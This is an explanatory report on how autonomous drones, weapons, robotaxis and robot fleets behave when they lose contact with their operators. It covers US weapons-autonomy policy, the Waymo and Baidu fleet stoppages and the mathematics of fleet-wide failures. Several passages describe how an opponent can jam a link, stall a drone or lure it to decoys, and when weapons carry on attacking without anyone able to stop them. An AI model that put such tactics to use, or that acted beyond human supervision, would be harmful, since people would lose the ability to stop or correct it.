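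These steps are meant to make the aircraft's route predictable rather than as fast as possible, because controllers need predictability just as they do when an uncrewed aircraft loses its link. The controller has the same clearance and flight plan as the pilot, so both can work out the same route and altitude. If the pilot could choose freely among three routes, the controller would have to keep other aircraft off all three.

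A pilot can depart from the rule in an emergency that needs immediate action, but a drone flying a stored procedure can do so only if someone has programmed it to.

### Acting on a purpose

Mission command is a way of giving orders that allows for lost contact and changed circumstances. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result it should achieve and the limits, and subordinates choose how to carry it out. If the plan stops making sense while the radio is down, they may change it to serve the purpose. The idea dates to the 19th-century Prussian army, and the US Army sets out its version in the doctrine publication ADP 6-0.

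Suppose six uncrewed trucks are carrying water to an infantry company on a hill. The radio is jammed and a bridge on their route is down. A lieutenant in charge of the convoy would look for another crossing. To do the same, the trucks would need something like this in storage:

| Part of the order | What the trucks store |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get water to the company by 18:00 |
| Choices left open | Route, speed and order of the trucks |
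| Fixed limits | Stay inside the marked corridor and out of the village |
| Priority in a conflict | Arrive late rather than leave the corridor |
| Assumption to check | The company is still on the hill |
| End of the permission | Turn back at 20:00 |

The fifth entry is easy to forget because a lieutenant would know without being told that the water is useless if the company has left. Without that entry, the trucks could follow their orders exactly and still unload the water on an empty hill.

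Each truck must also be able to tell on its own whether its instructions have been met. A purpose such as "deliver at least four of the six loads" would not work under jamming, because no truck could count how many others had arrived.

Mission command relies on trust built by training together, and a commander can hold a lieutenant responsible for a bad decision. With machines, testing has to replace that trust, and people remain responsible. Mission command also makes movements harder to predict, so it suits places where nobody else needs to know the exact route. Trucks could follow fixed routes on shared roads and choose their own path only inside a reserved corridor.

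### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covered semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It required developers to design those carried on uncrewed platforms, such as drones, not to select and attack new targets when communications were degraded or lost.

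The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, omits the rule, but other provisions apply to some of the same cases. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. A drone designed to choose its own targets once its link fails would have such a mode.

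The practical change is therefore smaller than it first appears. The 2012 rule was part of a list of uses that could go through ordinary approval, and senior officials could still approve a weapon outside that list. Both versions of the directive let senior officials decide whether to allow a deliberate switch to autonomous attack.

The 2012 rule and the 2023 text differ more on errors. Suppose a drone loses its link and its software locks onto the wrong truck. The 2012 rule required a design that would prevent this. The 2023 text covers this case only through general duties to test weapons and minimise failures, and it lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. Under that text, minimising failures means reducing them to an acceptable level, not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

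If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time its commander intended, both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive require it to end the attack or get further input from the operator. The 2023 version adds limits on area. A drone without a link cannot get further input, so it has to end the attack when it reaches a limit. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area.

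One new exemption in the 2023 text lets supervised autonomous weapons defend uncrewed vehicles without senior review, as long as they target equipment and not people. "Supervised" means that an operator can step in and stop an attack. Scharre notes that the old exemption required people to be near the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand. If the new kind of weapon is on an uncrewed boat and an opponent jams the link, nobody can supervise it. A designer should therefore decide whether the weapon stops firing as soon as supervision fails.

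It is hard to judge how much protection the senior review gives, partly because the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for urgent military need. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. In 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell what reviewers would demand of a weapon that becomes autonomous when it loses contact.

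### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons. A newer law also requires notice of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

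The memorandum sets two requirements that conflict when a link fails. It requires military AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires the Pentagon to ensure that no adversary can prevent the use of an AI system its forces depend on. An opponent could use jamming to disable a drone that stops when it loses its link, but nobody could monitor or correct a drone that carries on. The updated directive would need to settle which requirement takes priority, and for how long.

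In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require that operators be able to supervise weapons and stop an attack, and that weapons have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the Senate text's path through Congress as uncertain. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive a stop command, so a strict reading of the Senate rule would require it to end its attack on its own. A looser reading would allow a weapon that an operator can normally stop.

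### Where a selected target ends

The 2012 rule depended on the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may finish an attack after losing contact, because a person has already chosen the target. An autonomous weapon can choose a target itself once someone has activated it. The more broadly the operator may define the target, the more a semi-autonomous weapon can do on its own.

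An operator may select either a single target or a "specific target group", which the 2023 text defines as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, or every tank of a certain model, does not count. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the new directive.

| What the drone does after losing its link | How the 2023 directive treats it |
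|---|---|
| Attacks the one vehicle its operator selected | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Attacks vehicles in a particular formation its operator selected | Semi-autonomous; no senior review |
| Searches for those vehicles after the formation has scattered | Unclear |
| Searches for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous; needs senior review unless exempt or waived |

The table assumes that the drone has no other autonomous mode.

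Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes an unclear case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones search for individual tanks nearby, they may be attacking vehicles that nobody selected, and it is unclear who would be responsible for a mistake.

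The search area grows quickly. At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes, the circle is four times as large. Other tanks may have entered it, along with civilian vehicles that the software could mistake for tanks.

Weapons already in use vary in how much they can do without contact with an operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that explodes on its target, could continue towards a selected target after losing contact. In a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their course without a signal and use onboard cameras to identify and rank targets. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator.

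Just Security argues that the Pentagon should keep the basic definitions but specify how tightly bound a target group has to be and explain how the categories apply to networks in which one system finds targets and another attacks them. Clearer terms would help commanders, companies and Congress understand what they are approving.

There are also reasonable grounds for leaving the directive's main standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", somewhat open. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A missile fired at a warship far from land, for example, needs less supervision than a drone over a town. A detailed definition might also become outdated quickly.

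These reasons are weaker grounds for leaving "specific target group" undefined, because software has to apply that limit after contact fails, when nobody can interpret it. The Pentagon could let the limit vary between missions and still require a number for each one. For example, an operator's selection could expire after ten minutes, or when the drone loses sight of the group.

A limit on a drone's actions can fail when the communications link is lost if that limit exists only in an operating procedure. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself, although an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. If the link fails, the operator cannot approve or refuse an attack, so the drone's own software must treat missing approval as a refusal.

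### When an opponent causes the silence

Military links also fail by accident, as when US Navy boats lost their Starlink satellite connection. But an opponent who knows what a drone does when it loses its link can jam the link to trigger that behaviour, and how much the opponent gains depends on the behaviour.

| Known fallback behaviour | What the opponent may gain by jamming |
|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | Protects the target, and may be able to follow the drone to its crew |
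| Hold position | Gets a stationary drone whose battery is running down |
| Land | May capture the drone and its stored orders |
| Continue to the selected target | Prevents the operator from calling off the attack or correcting it |
| Search for new targets | Can draw the drone towards decoys |

A jammer can stall a drone by transmitting only some of the time. Suppose a drone holds position after five seconds without contact and moves on only after 30 seconds of good contact. An opponent could keep it in place until its battery ran low by repeatedly jamming for five seconds and pausing for just under 30, which means transmitting only about a seventh of the time. The long wait before resuming is sensible on an unreliable link, but here it helps the opponent. The operator could use the pauses to override the rule, or the drone could switch to another plan after the third interruption.

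A fallback is harder to exploit when it is unpredictable. Suppose drones can return through any of three corridors, and the opponent can ambush only one. If the drones always use the same corridor, the opponent can wait there. If they choose at random, each drone's chance of meeting the ambush falls to one in three. Ten drones that choose one corridor as a group will either all meet the ambush or all avoid it. If each drone chooses separately, some will almost certainly meet it, but on average only about three will.

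The same randomness endangers friendly forces. Air-defence crews who don't know which corridor the drones will use may mistake them for an attack, and helicopter pilots would have to stay out of all three corridors. Air traffic controllers would have the same problem with a pilot who chose freely after a radio failure.

Commanders can reduce the conflict by making the random choice before the mission and sharing it only with friendly units. The drones then store that day's corridor, and friendly crews keep it clear. This makes the drones predictable to friendly forces but not to the opponent, as long as the plan stays secret. The opponent could still learn the corridor from a captured drone or by watching the first few return, so commanders should change it often.

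Some parts of a drone's fallback behavior should never vary. The drone can change its route or waiting time, but it should always avoid areas where friendly troops or civilians are, and it should never add targets. An opponent who knows these limits can exploit them, for instance by moving equipment into a protected area, but random exceptions would put the people there at risk.

STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for larger uncrewed aircraft, requires an approved strategy for loss of the command link. The strategy must appear in the flight manual and include automatic attempts to restore the link. The standard covers safe flight, not whether a drone may attack. A manual can describe how the crew sets a return route without revealing the route for a particular day.

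### More autonomy or tighter limits

Some people call for more autonomy in weapons because of the threat of jamming. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that US forces need autonomous weapons because they may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. In his view, the war in Ukraine has shown how easily electronic warfare disrupts weapons that depend on a remote pilot. Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023.

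Horowitz gives the example of a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch. Nobody can call it back, but the same is true of some existing missiles. Horowitz thinks its use meets the directive's requirement for human judgment because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has decided to launch. He notes that the directive does not require a "human in the loop", and suggests dropping the phrase because it wrongly implies constant supervision.

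Human Rights Watch disagrees with this standard and wants a treaty that bans weapons which by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The group prefers the word "control" because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. If the link is lost, an operator who judged correctly at launch can no longer stop the weapon when a school bus drives into the area or a ceasefire begins.

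The main disagreement is therefore about whether a decision made before launch is enough. The answer depends partly on how long the weapon operates after that decision. A commander who launches a missile with a one-minute flight has a fairly good idea of what will be near the target, since a car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than a kilometre in that time. If a drone searches for two hours, the same car could travel 100 kilometres, so the commander knows much less about who will be there when the drone strikes.

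Horowitz's argument also depends on where the weapon is used. He writes that it is easier to show that autonomous weapons work against ships and aircraft than against individual people. His argument is strongest for a short attack on a warship in open water, because the weapon has little time to go wrong and few civilians are likely to be nearby. It is much weaker for a long search in a town, where recognising a combatant is difficult even with a working link.

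His example of the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, has little bearing on lost links. The gun is on a crewed ship, where an operator switches on its automatic mode. The operator of an uncrewed boat would be at the other end of a radio link that an opponent may be jamming.

Militaries could give drones more autonomy while tightening some limits on its use. A drone could continue under jamming for a set number of minutes, inside a set area and only against equipment its operator had selected. It would then break off and fly to a prepared recovery site. These limits would not satisfy people who believe that someone must always be able to stop an attack. Some missions would also fail, because an opponent could save a target by hiding it until the time ran out.

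## Fleets that stopped all at once

Most of the public evidence about fleets that stop together comes from robotaxis and uncrewed boats. People can see a car stopped in a street, and in California a regulator can ask its operator for figures. When all the robots in a warehouse stop, the operator can usually keep it private.

In the four cases below, the vehicles lost central help in different ways. The US Navy's boats lost their satellite link, and Baidu's cars in Wuhan may have lost theirs. Waymo's cars had to wait too long for answers from remote staff in December 2025 and got stuck in a traffic jam in July 2026.

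### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. According to the company's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

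The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals; by its account, the cars have no notable problems with them for some hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
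| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |
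| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out |

The confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages, when few cars needed help at once. In this blackout, hundreds of cars reached dark signals within a few hours, and they all relied on the same remote staff. Waymo's roughly 70 remote agents work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The sun set just before 5 p.m., so darkness may have made the cars' readings less certain, but Waymo's filing does not mention this.

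Cars waiting for an answer blocked the traffic behind them, including other Waymo cars, even those that needed no confirmation themselves. Fortune reports that one resident saw five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his home. Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have added to the delays caused by the staff shortage.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, almost two per car. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The figure counts stops, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also includes stops with other causes, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle.

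Even if all of those stops happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the 7,000 crossings went ahead without such a stop. The rule therefore worked most of the time, but the remaining cases still blocked streets across the city.

SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned several cars. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. These counts are probably too low, because city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. The staff recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

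The company's emergency hotline also fell behind. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly. The cars still had to finish trips, park or drive back to a depot, and some of those routes would have led through more dark signals. Waymo told its cars to pull over so it could bring them back in waves.

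### Management or software

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

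Other experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the mobile networks that connect the cars to remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. In a later filing, Waymo instead blamed the number of requests. Most of the stopped cars eventually drove on, which fits Waymo's explanation but doesn't rule out gaps in coverage.

The filing supports Koopman's point about timing, because Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after the surge in requests began. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo said that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would come back had been too optimistic.

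Waymo had an earlier warning about its hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls during another emergency, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, according to SFMTA.

But the cars' software also contributed, even though it worked as designed. It made a car wait until an agent answered, and Waymo mentions no time limit after which the car would do something else, such as turn away from the intersection and park. More staff would have shortened the queue, but many cars would not have joined it at all under a better rule.

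An alert now warns Waymo's staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly rise. A product director told the hearing that the company can now also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals without contacting remote staff (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

This reduces the surge at its source, but only if the blackout notice reaches the cars. If an earthquake cuts both the power and the mobile network, cars that haven't received the notice may go back to sending help requests when nobody can answer. A mistaken notice would also affect every car in the area at once.

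At the hearing, Waymo took responsibility for poor communication with the city. It declined to say how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. It is also unclear how many of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the confirmation rule caused a blockage.

### California's response

Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the figure three weeks later, but argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the state's current rulemaking.

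San Francisco's agencies disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and exercises with the city to test them. They also want companies to disclose the number, duration and location of stops. Without this information, a city can't tell whether cars keep blocking the same fire station or bus route.

In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and how it communicates with passengers. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the company's expansion to more of Northern and Southern California on 14 August.

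San Diego's transit operator had objected that Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the December blackout as an example. The commission's staff replied that this was not a valid ground for protest. Another agency, the Department of Motor Vehicles, decides whether the cars can operate safely on the road, and broader policy belongs in the rulemaking. The approval therefore doesn't show that the commission found the risk of a mass stoppage acceptable.

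### Wuhan's stopped taxis

On 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected.

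Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. Police reported no injuries. Wang writes in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that videos showed other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

Stopping in a lane is especially dangerous on a fast road. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 69 metres to stop. If a bend or a truck hides the stopped car until the driver is closer than that, the driver has to swerve to avoid hitting it.

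The police attributed the incident to a suspected "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. That explanation does not identify which system failed or why the cars stopped in traffic.

According to press accounts, Apollo Go told some passengers that there was a network problem. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with the central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot.

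Designers should not treat the Wuhan stoppage as a proven example of a lost-link rule going wrong. A lost link would explain why so many cars stopped on different roads at about the same time, but a faulty software update or a wrong command from the centre could produce the same pattern.

One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road and left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. This car could therefore move by then, but it is unclear whether it could have pulled over at the start, as Zhu says such cars ideally should.

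Some passengers had trouble getting help, and some waited nearly two hours. The emergency system repeatedly cut off one passenger, who phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button and got out.

Police, transport officials and company staff went to the scene, and Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. A city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. In August, passengers could again book cars in three districts. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the restart was limited mainly to suburban roads, and that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs. It is unclear whether the city has published its findings.

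### China's halt on new permits

In April, China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and published in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or expand to new cities. Two of Baidu's competitors said their existing services were running normally. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

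Regulators also told local governments to review their own arrangements and improve safety monitoring. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), which again relies on unnamed sources. Tessier (2026), in *Robotaxis en Chine*, reports that the new permits covered only testing and that each city still had to do its own safety assessment. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta, for tests in Shenzhen.

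A proposed national standard addresses the suspected cause more directly. According to the 凤凰网科技 commentary, drafters completed a version for final approval on 16 June. It would require an automated vehicle to respond reasonably without relying on remote staff when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

This requirement would cover both a lost link in Wuhan and an overloaded support team in San Francisco. But like the definition of a minimal risk condition, it might still allow a stop in a fast lane, depending on what counts as "reasonable".

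A halt on permits limits how many vehicles the next failure can affect, but it doesn't change the rules that vehicles already on the road follow. California let Waymo's fleet grow while the company made repairs, so another failure could affect more cars if the repairs are inadequate.

### Boats without a satellite link

In August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network cut communications to two dozen uncrewed boats during a US Navy test off California, stopping the test for almost an hour. Reuters revealed the incident in April 2026 in an investigation that MarineLink published as *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

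Reuters describes the boats as bobbing on the water but does not report what their software made them do. They may have drifted with their engines off or used power to hold position. In a current of 1 knot, a drifting boat moves almost 1.9 kilometres in an hour. That could be dangerous near rocks or a shipping lane, but it may do little harm in open water, especially if all the boats drift in the same direction.

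The report mentions no collisions or damage, but that is little evidence of how safe the boats' fallback behaviour was. It also doesn't specify whether the boats had a backup link or exactly how the Navy resumed the test.

An earlier test showed that a fleet can overload its own connection. In April 2025, several uncrewed boats and flying drones needed so much data that Starlink struggled to keep them reliably connected. A Navy safety report blamed this load, along with problems in radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

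Suppose each boat normally sends 5 megabits of video and other data per second, and the link can carry 50. Ten boats fill it, so an eleventh can slow the connection for all of them. A backup link with the same capacity would have the same problem. A much smaller one could work if the boats stopped sending video and used it only for positions, fault reports and stop commands.

### A traffic jam and empty batteries

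On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge caused gridlock in San Francisco, and dozens of Waymo cars stalled in it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them away. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours.

Waiting is normally safe for a car in a jam, but an electric robotaxi's computers and sensors use power while it stands still. If a car has 6 kilowatt-hours left and uses 2 kilowatts, it can wait three hours. After that, it can't drive away when the road clears, and it may block cars that still have power.

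It is unclear how much charge the cars had at the start, or whether they had a rule for leaving before the battery ran low. Such a rule would need to account for traffic, because a car that turns back with just enough charge for a normal trip can run out in a jam. It is also unclear how much of the jam was caused by Waymo's cars rather than other traffic.

The blackout notices Waymo introduced after December would not have solved this problem, because they deal with dark traffic signals rather than crowds. Fixing one trigger may not protect a fleet from another that causes the same kind of standstill.

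### What carries over to other robots

Any fleet whose robots ask people for help can develop a queue like the one in San Francisco. Suppose robots in the invented warehouse ask an operator for confirmation when a junction's warning light fails. Five operators can handle one broken light, but a power cut that disables every light can make most of the 200 robots ask within minutes. The robots therefore need a second rule for what to do when no one answers.

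The same power cut could also disable the wireless network, doors and chargers. In San Francisco, the blackout affected both the traffic signals and Waymo's own facilities. A designer therefore has to check whether the event that triggers a fallback will also disable anything the fallback needs.

Warehouse robots have some advantages over cars. They move more slowly, carry no passengers, and work in an area that the operator can close to people. Staff can also push a stopped truck out of the way, although until they do, it can block a narrow aisle.

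Melbourne's light show is more relevant to drones than these cases, because drones can't wait indefinitely in the air. The most relevant case for humanoids is the traffic jam of 4 July, because humanoids also drain their batteries while they stand and wait.

The following table compares what the vehicles had in common in each case. The rules for Wuhan and the July traffic jam are inferences from press accounts.

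| Case | Shared trigger | Shared rule | Shared resource that ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Blackout that disabled traffic signals | Ask remote staff in some cases and wait for an answer | Remote agents' time, then road space |
| Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | "System failure", possibly a lost link to the central system | Probably to stop on the spot | Support staff's time and road space |
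| US Navy, off California, August 2025 | Starlink outage | Not reported | Satellite connection |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Gridlock after a fireworks show | Probably to wait in traffic | Road space, then battery charge in several cars |

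## When shared fallback rules spread a failure and when they contain it

A fleet-wide standstill usually happens when a trigger reaches many robots at once, a rule makes them all respond in the same way, and they then all need the same limited resource. In the invented warehouse, this could happen if the coordinator's server failed, all 200 trucks followed the rule "drive to your parking bay", and the main aisle could take only 10 of them a minute. Removing one of these conditions is often enough to prevent the standstill. If every truck had a bay in its own storage aisle, all 200 could still fall back in the same second without queuing in the main aisle.

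### How often the whole fleet falls back together

Suppose each robot enters its fallback behaviour once every 1,000 hours on average. If these events are independent, the chance that exactly 20 of the 200 robots do so within the same hour is:

C(200, 20) × 0.001²⁰ × 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁻³³

That would practically never happen. But the robots share a server, a network and software, so the events are not independent. The beta-factor model, a standard model of common-cause failure, allows for this by splitting each robot's failure rate λ in two. A share β comes from causes that hit every robot at once, and the rest comes from causes that hit one robot alone:

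rate of fleet-wide fallback = β × λ

If β is 5%, the whole fleet falls back together 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 times an hour, or once every 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years) of continuous operation.

This risk can be easy to miss in operating records. In 20,000 hours, the fleet would have about 3,800 fallbacks by single robots and one by all 200 together. An operator who counts incidents would put the shared portion at 0.03%, although one in 20 of each robot's fallbacks has a shared cause. The fleet also has a 65% chance of completing its first year without a fleet-wide event, so a clean first year is weak evidence that the risk is low.

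More reliable robots don't solve the problem either. If new radios prevented nine out of ten single-robot failures, the fleet-wide event would still happen once every 20,000 hours.

The model is crude because it assumes that a cause affects either one robot or all of them, but a failed network switch might cut off 80. A designer can get a more useful estimate by listing each shared cause, how often it occurs and how many robots it affects.

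### How far one stop spreads

A stopped robot can halt others that need to get past it. Let m be the average number of robots that each stopped robot halts directly. One initial stop then halts m robots, those halt m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first robot, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

| Robots that each stop halts directly (m) | Expected total per initial stop |
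|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit except the size of the fleet |

Small reductions in m lower the expected total most when m is close to 1. Cutting m from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total by only a sixth.

The value of m depends on where robots stop. Suppose a truck that stops in a storage aisle halts 0.3 others on average, and one that stops in the main aisle halts 2. If 10% of stops happen in the main aisle, m is 0.47 and an initial stop leads to about 1.9 stopped trucks in total. If half of the stops happen there, m is 1.15 and the standstill can spread through the building. The tipping point, where m equals 1, is at about 41%. A rule that trucks leave the main aisle before they stop can therefore keep a standstill from spreading.

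An operator can estimate m by counting how many robots each past stop held up. This estimate will be too low for an outage, because a working coordinator routes other robots around a stopped one. The formula also assumes that every stop is equally disruptive, but later stops tend to occur near the first, where they may block robots that are already stuck or cut off another busy junction.

### The queue for human help

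At one minute per request, the five operators need 2 minutes to clear 10 simultaneous requests and 40 minutes to clear 200. The 10 robots wait a total of 15 robot-minutes and the 200 wait 4,100, so 20 times as many requests cause about 270 times as much waiting. Robots that wait longer also block more traffic, which raises m.

A queue can outlast the problem that caused it. Suppose the robots normally send three requests a minute and the operators can answer five. If a brief power cut causes 200 extra requests to arrive at once, the backlog shrinks by two a minute and takes 100 minutes to clear.

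Now suppose each robot repeats its request once if it gets no answer within five minutes, and each repeat also takes an operator a minute. After five minutes, the operators have answered 25 requests, and the other 175 robots ask again. From then on, every new request also arrives twice. The operators receive six requests a minute but can answer only five, so the backlog keeps growing long after the power is back.

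This is a metastable failure. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such failures in large computer systems. Huang (2022) explains that a trigger temporarily overloads a system in a vulnerable state, and the overload then creates more work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, retries cause more than half of these failures, and outages of 4 to 10 hours are common.

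Recovery can require a much lower load than normal operation does. In an example from Charapko (2024), a system can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 750. Once overloaded, it recovers only if the load drops below 500. These numbers fit a system in which every failed request arrives twice, because 750 requests then become 1,500 and 500 become 1,000. For the five warehouse operators, the equivalent limit is 2.5 new requests a minute. At two a minute, the backlog would take almost six hours to clear instead of 67 minutes.

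Huang also shows that the closer a system runs to its capacity, the smaller the trigger needed to make it fail. A company that employs just enough operators for a normal day therefore saves money but makes its fleet more vulnerable.

Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues' view that the root cause is the feedback loop, not the trigger, because many triggers can lead to the same state. In the warehouse, the loop is easy to break by having a robot's repeated request replace its earlier one instead of joining the queue. The 200 requests then take no longer than they would without repeats, whatever triggered them.

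Other loops are harder to find because each part looks sensible alone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to cycles of interaction between components that are each stabilising in isolation. Suppose each robot sends the coordinator a full status report when it reconnects, and an overloaded coordinator drops its connections to protect itself. Both rules are reasonable, but if 200 robots reconnect together, their reports overload the coordinator, it drops them all, and they reconnect and send their reports again. This example involves overload, but the paper notes that metastable failures do not always appear that way.

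*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding such conditions in advance with queueing models, simulators and emulated services. The arithmetic above is a very simple version of this, and a designer can do it before buying any robots.

### The solar inverters that shared one threshold

The best-documented case of a dangerous shared fallback rule comes from the electricity grid. Continental Europe's grid normally runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when power stations generate more than people use and falls when they generate less. According to a presentation of the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by the FNN, the German forum for network technology, generators on Germany's low-voltage network had to disconnect as soon as the frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

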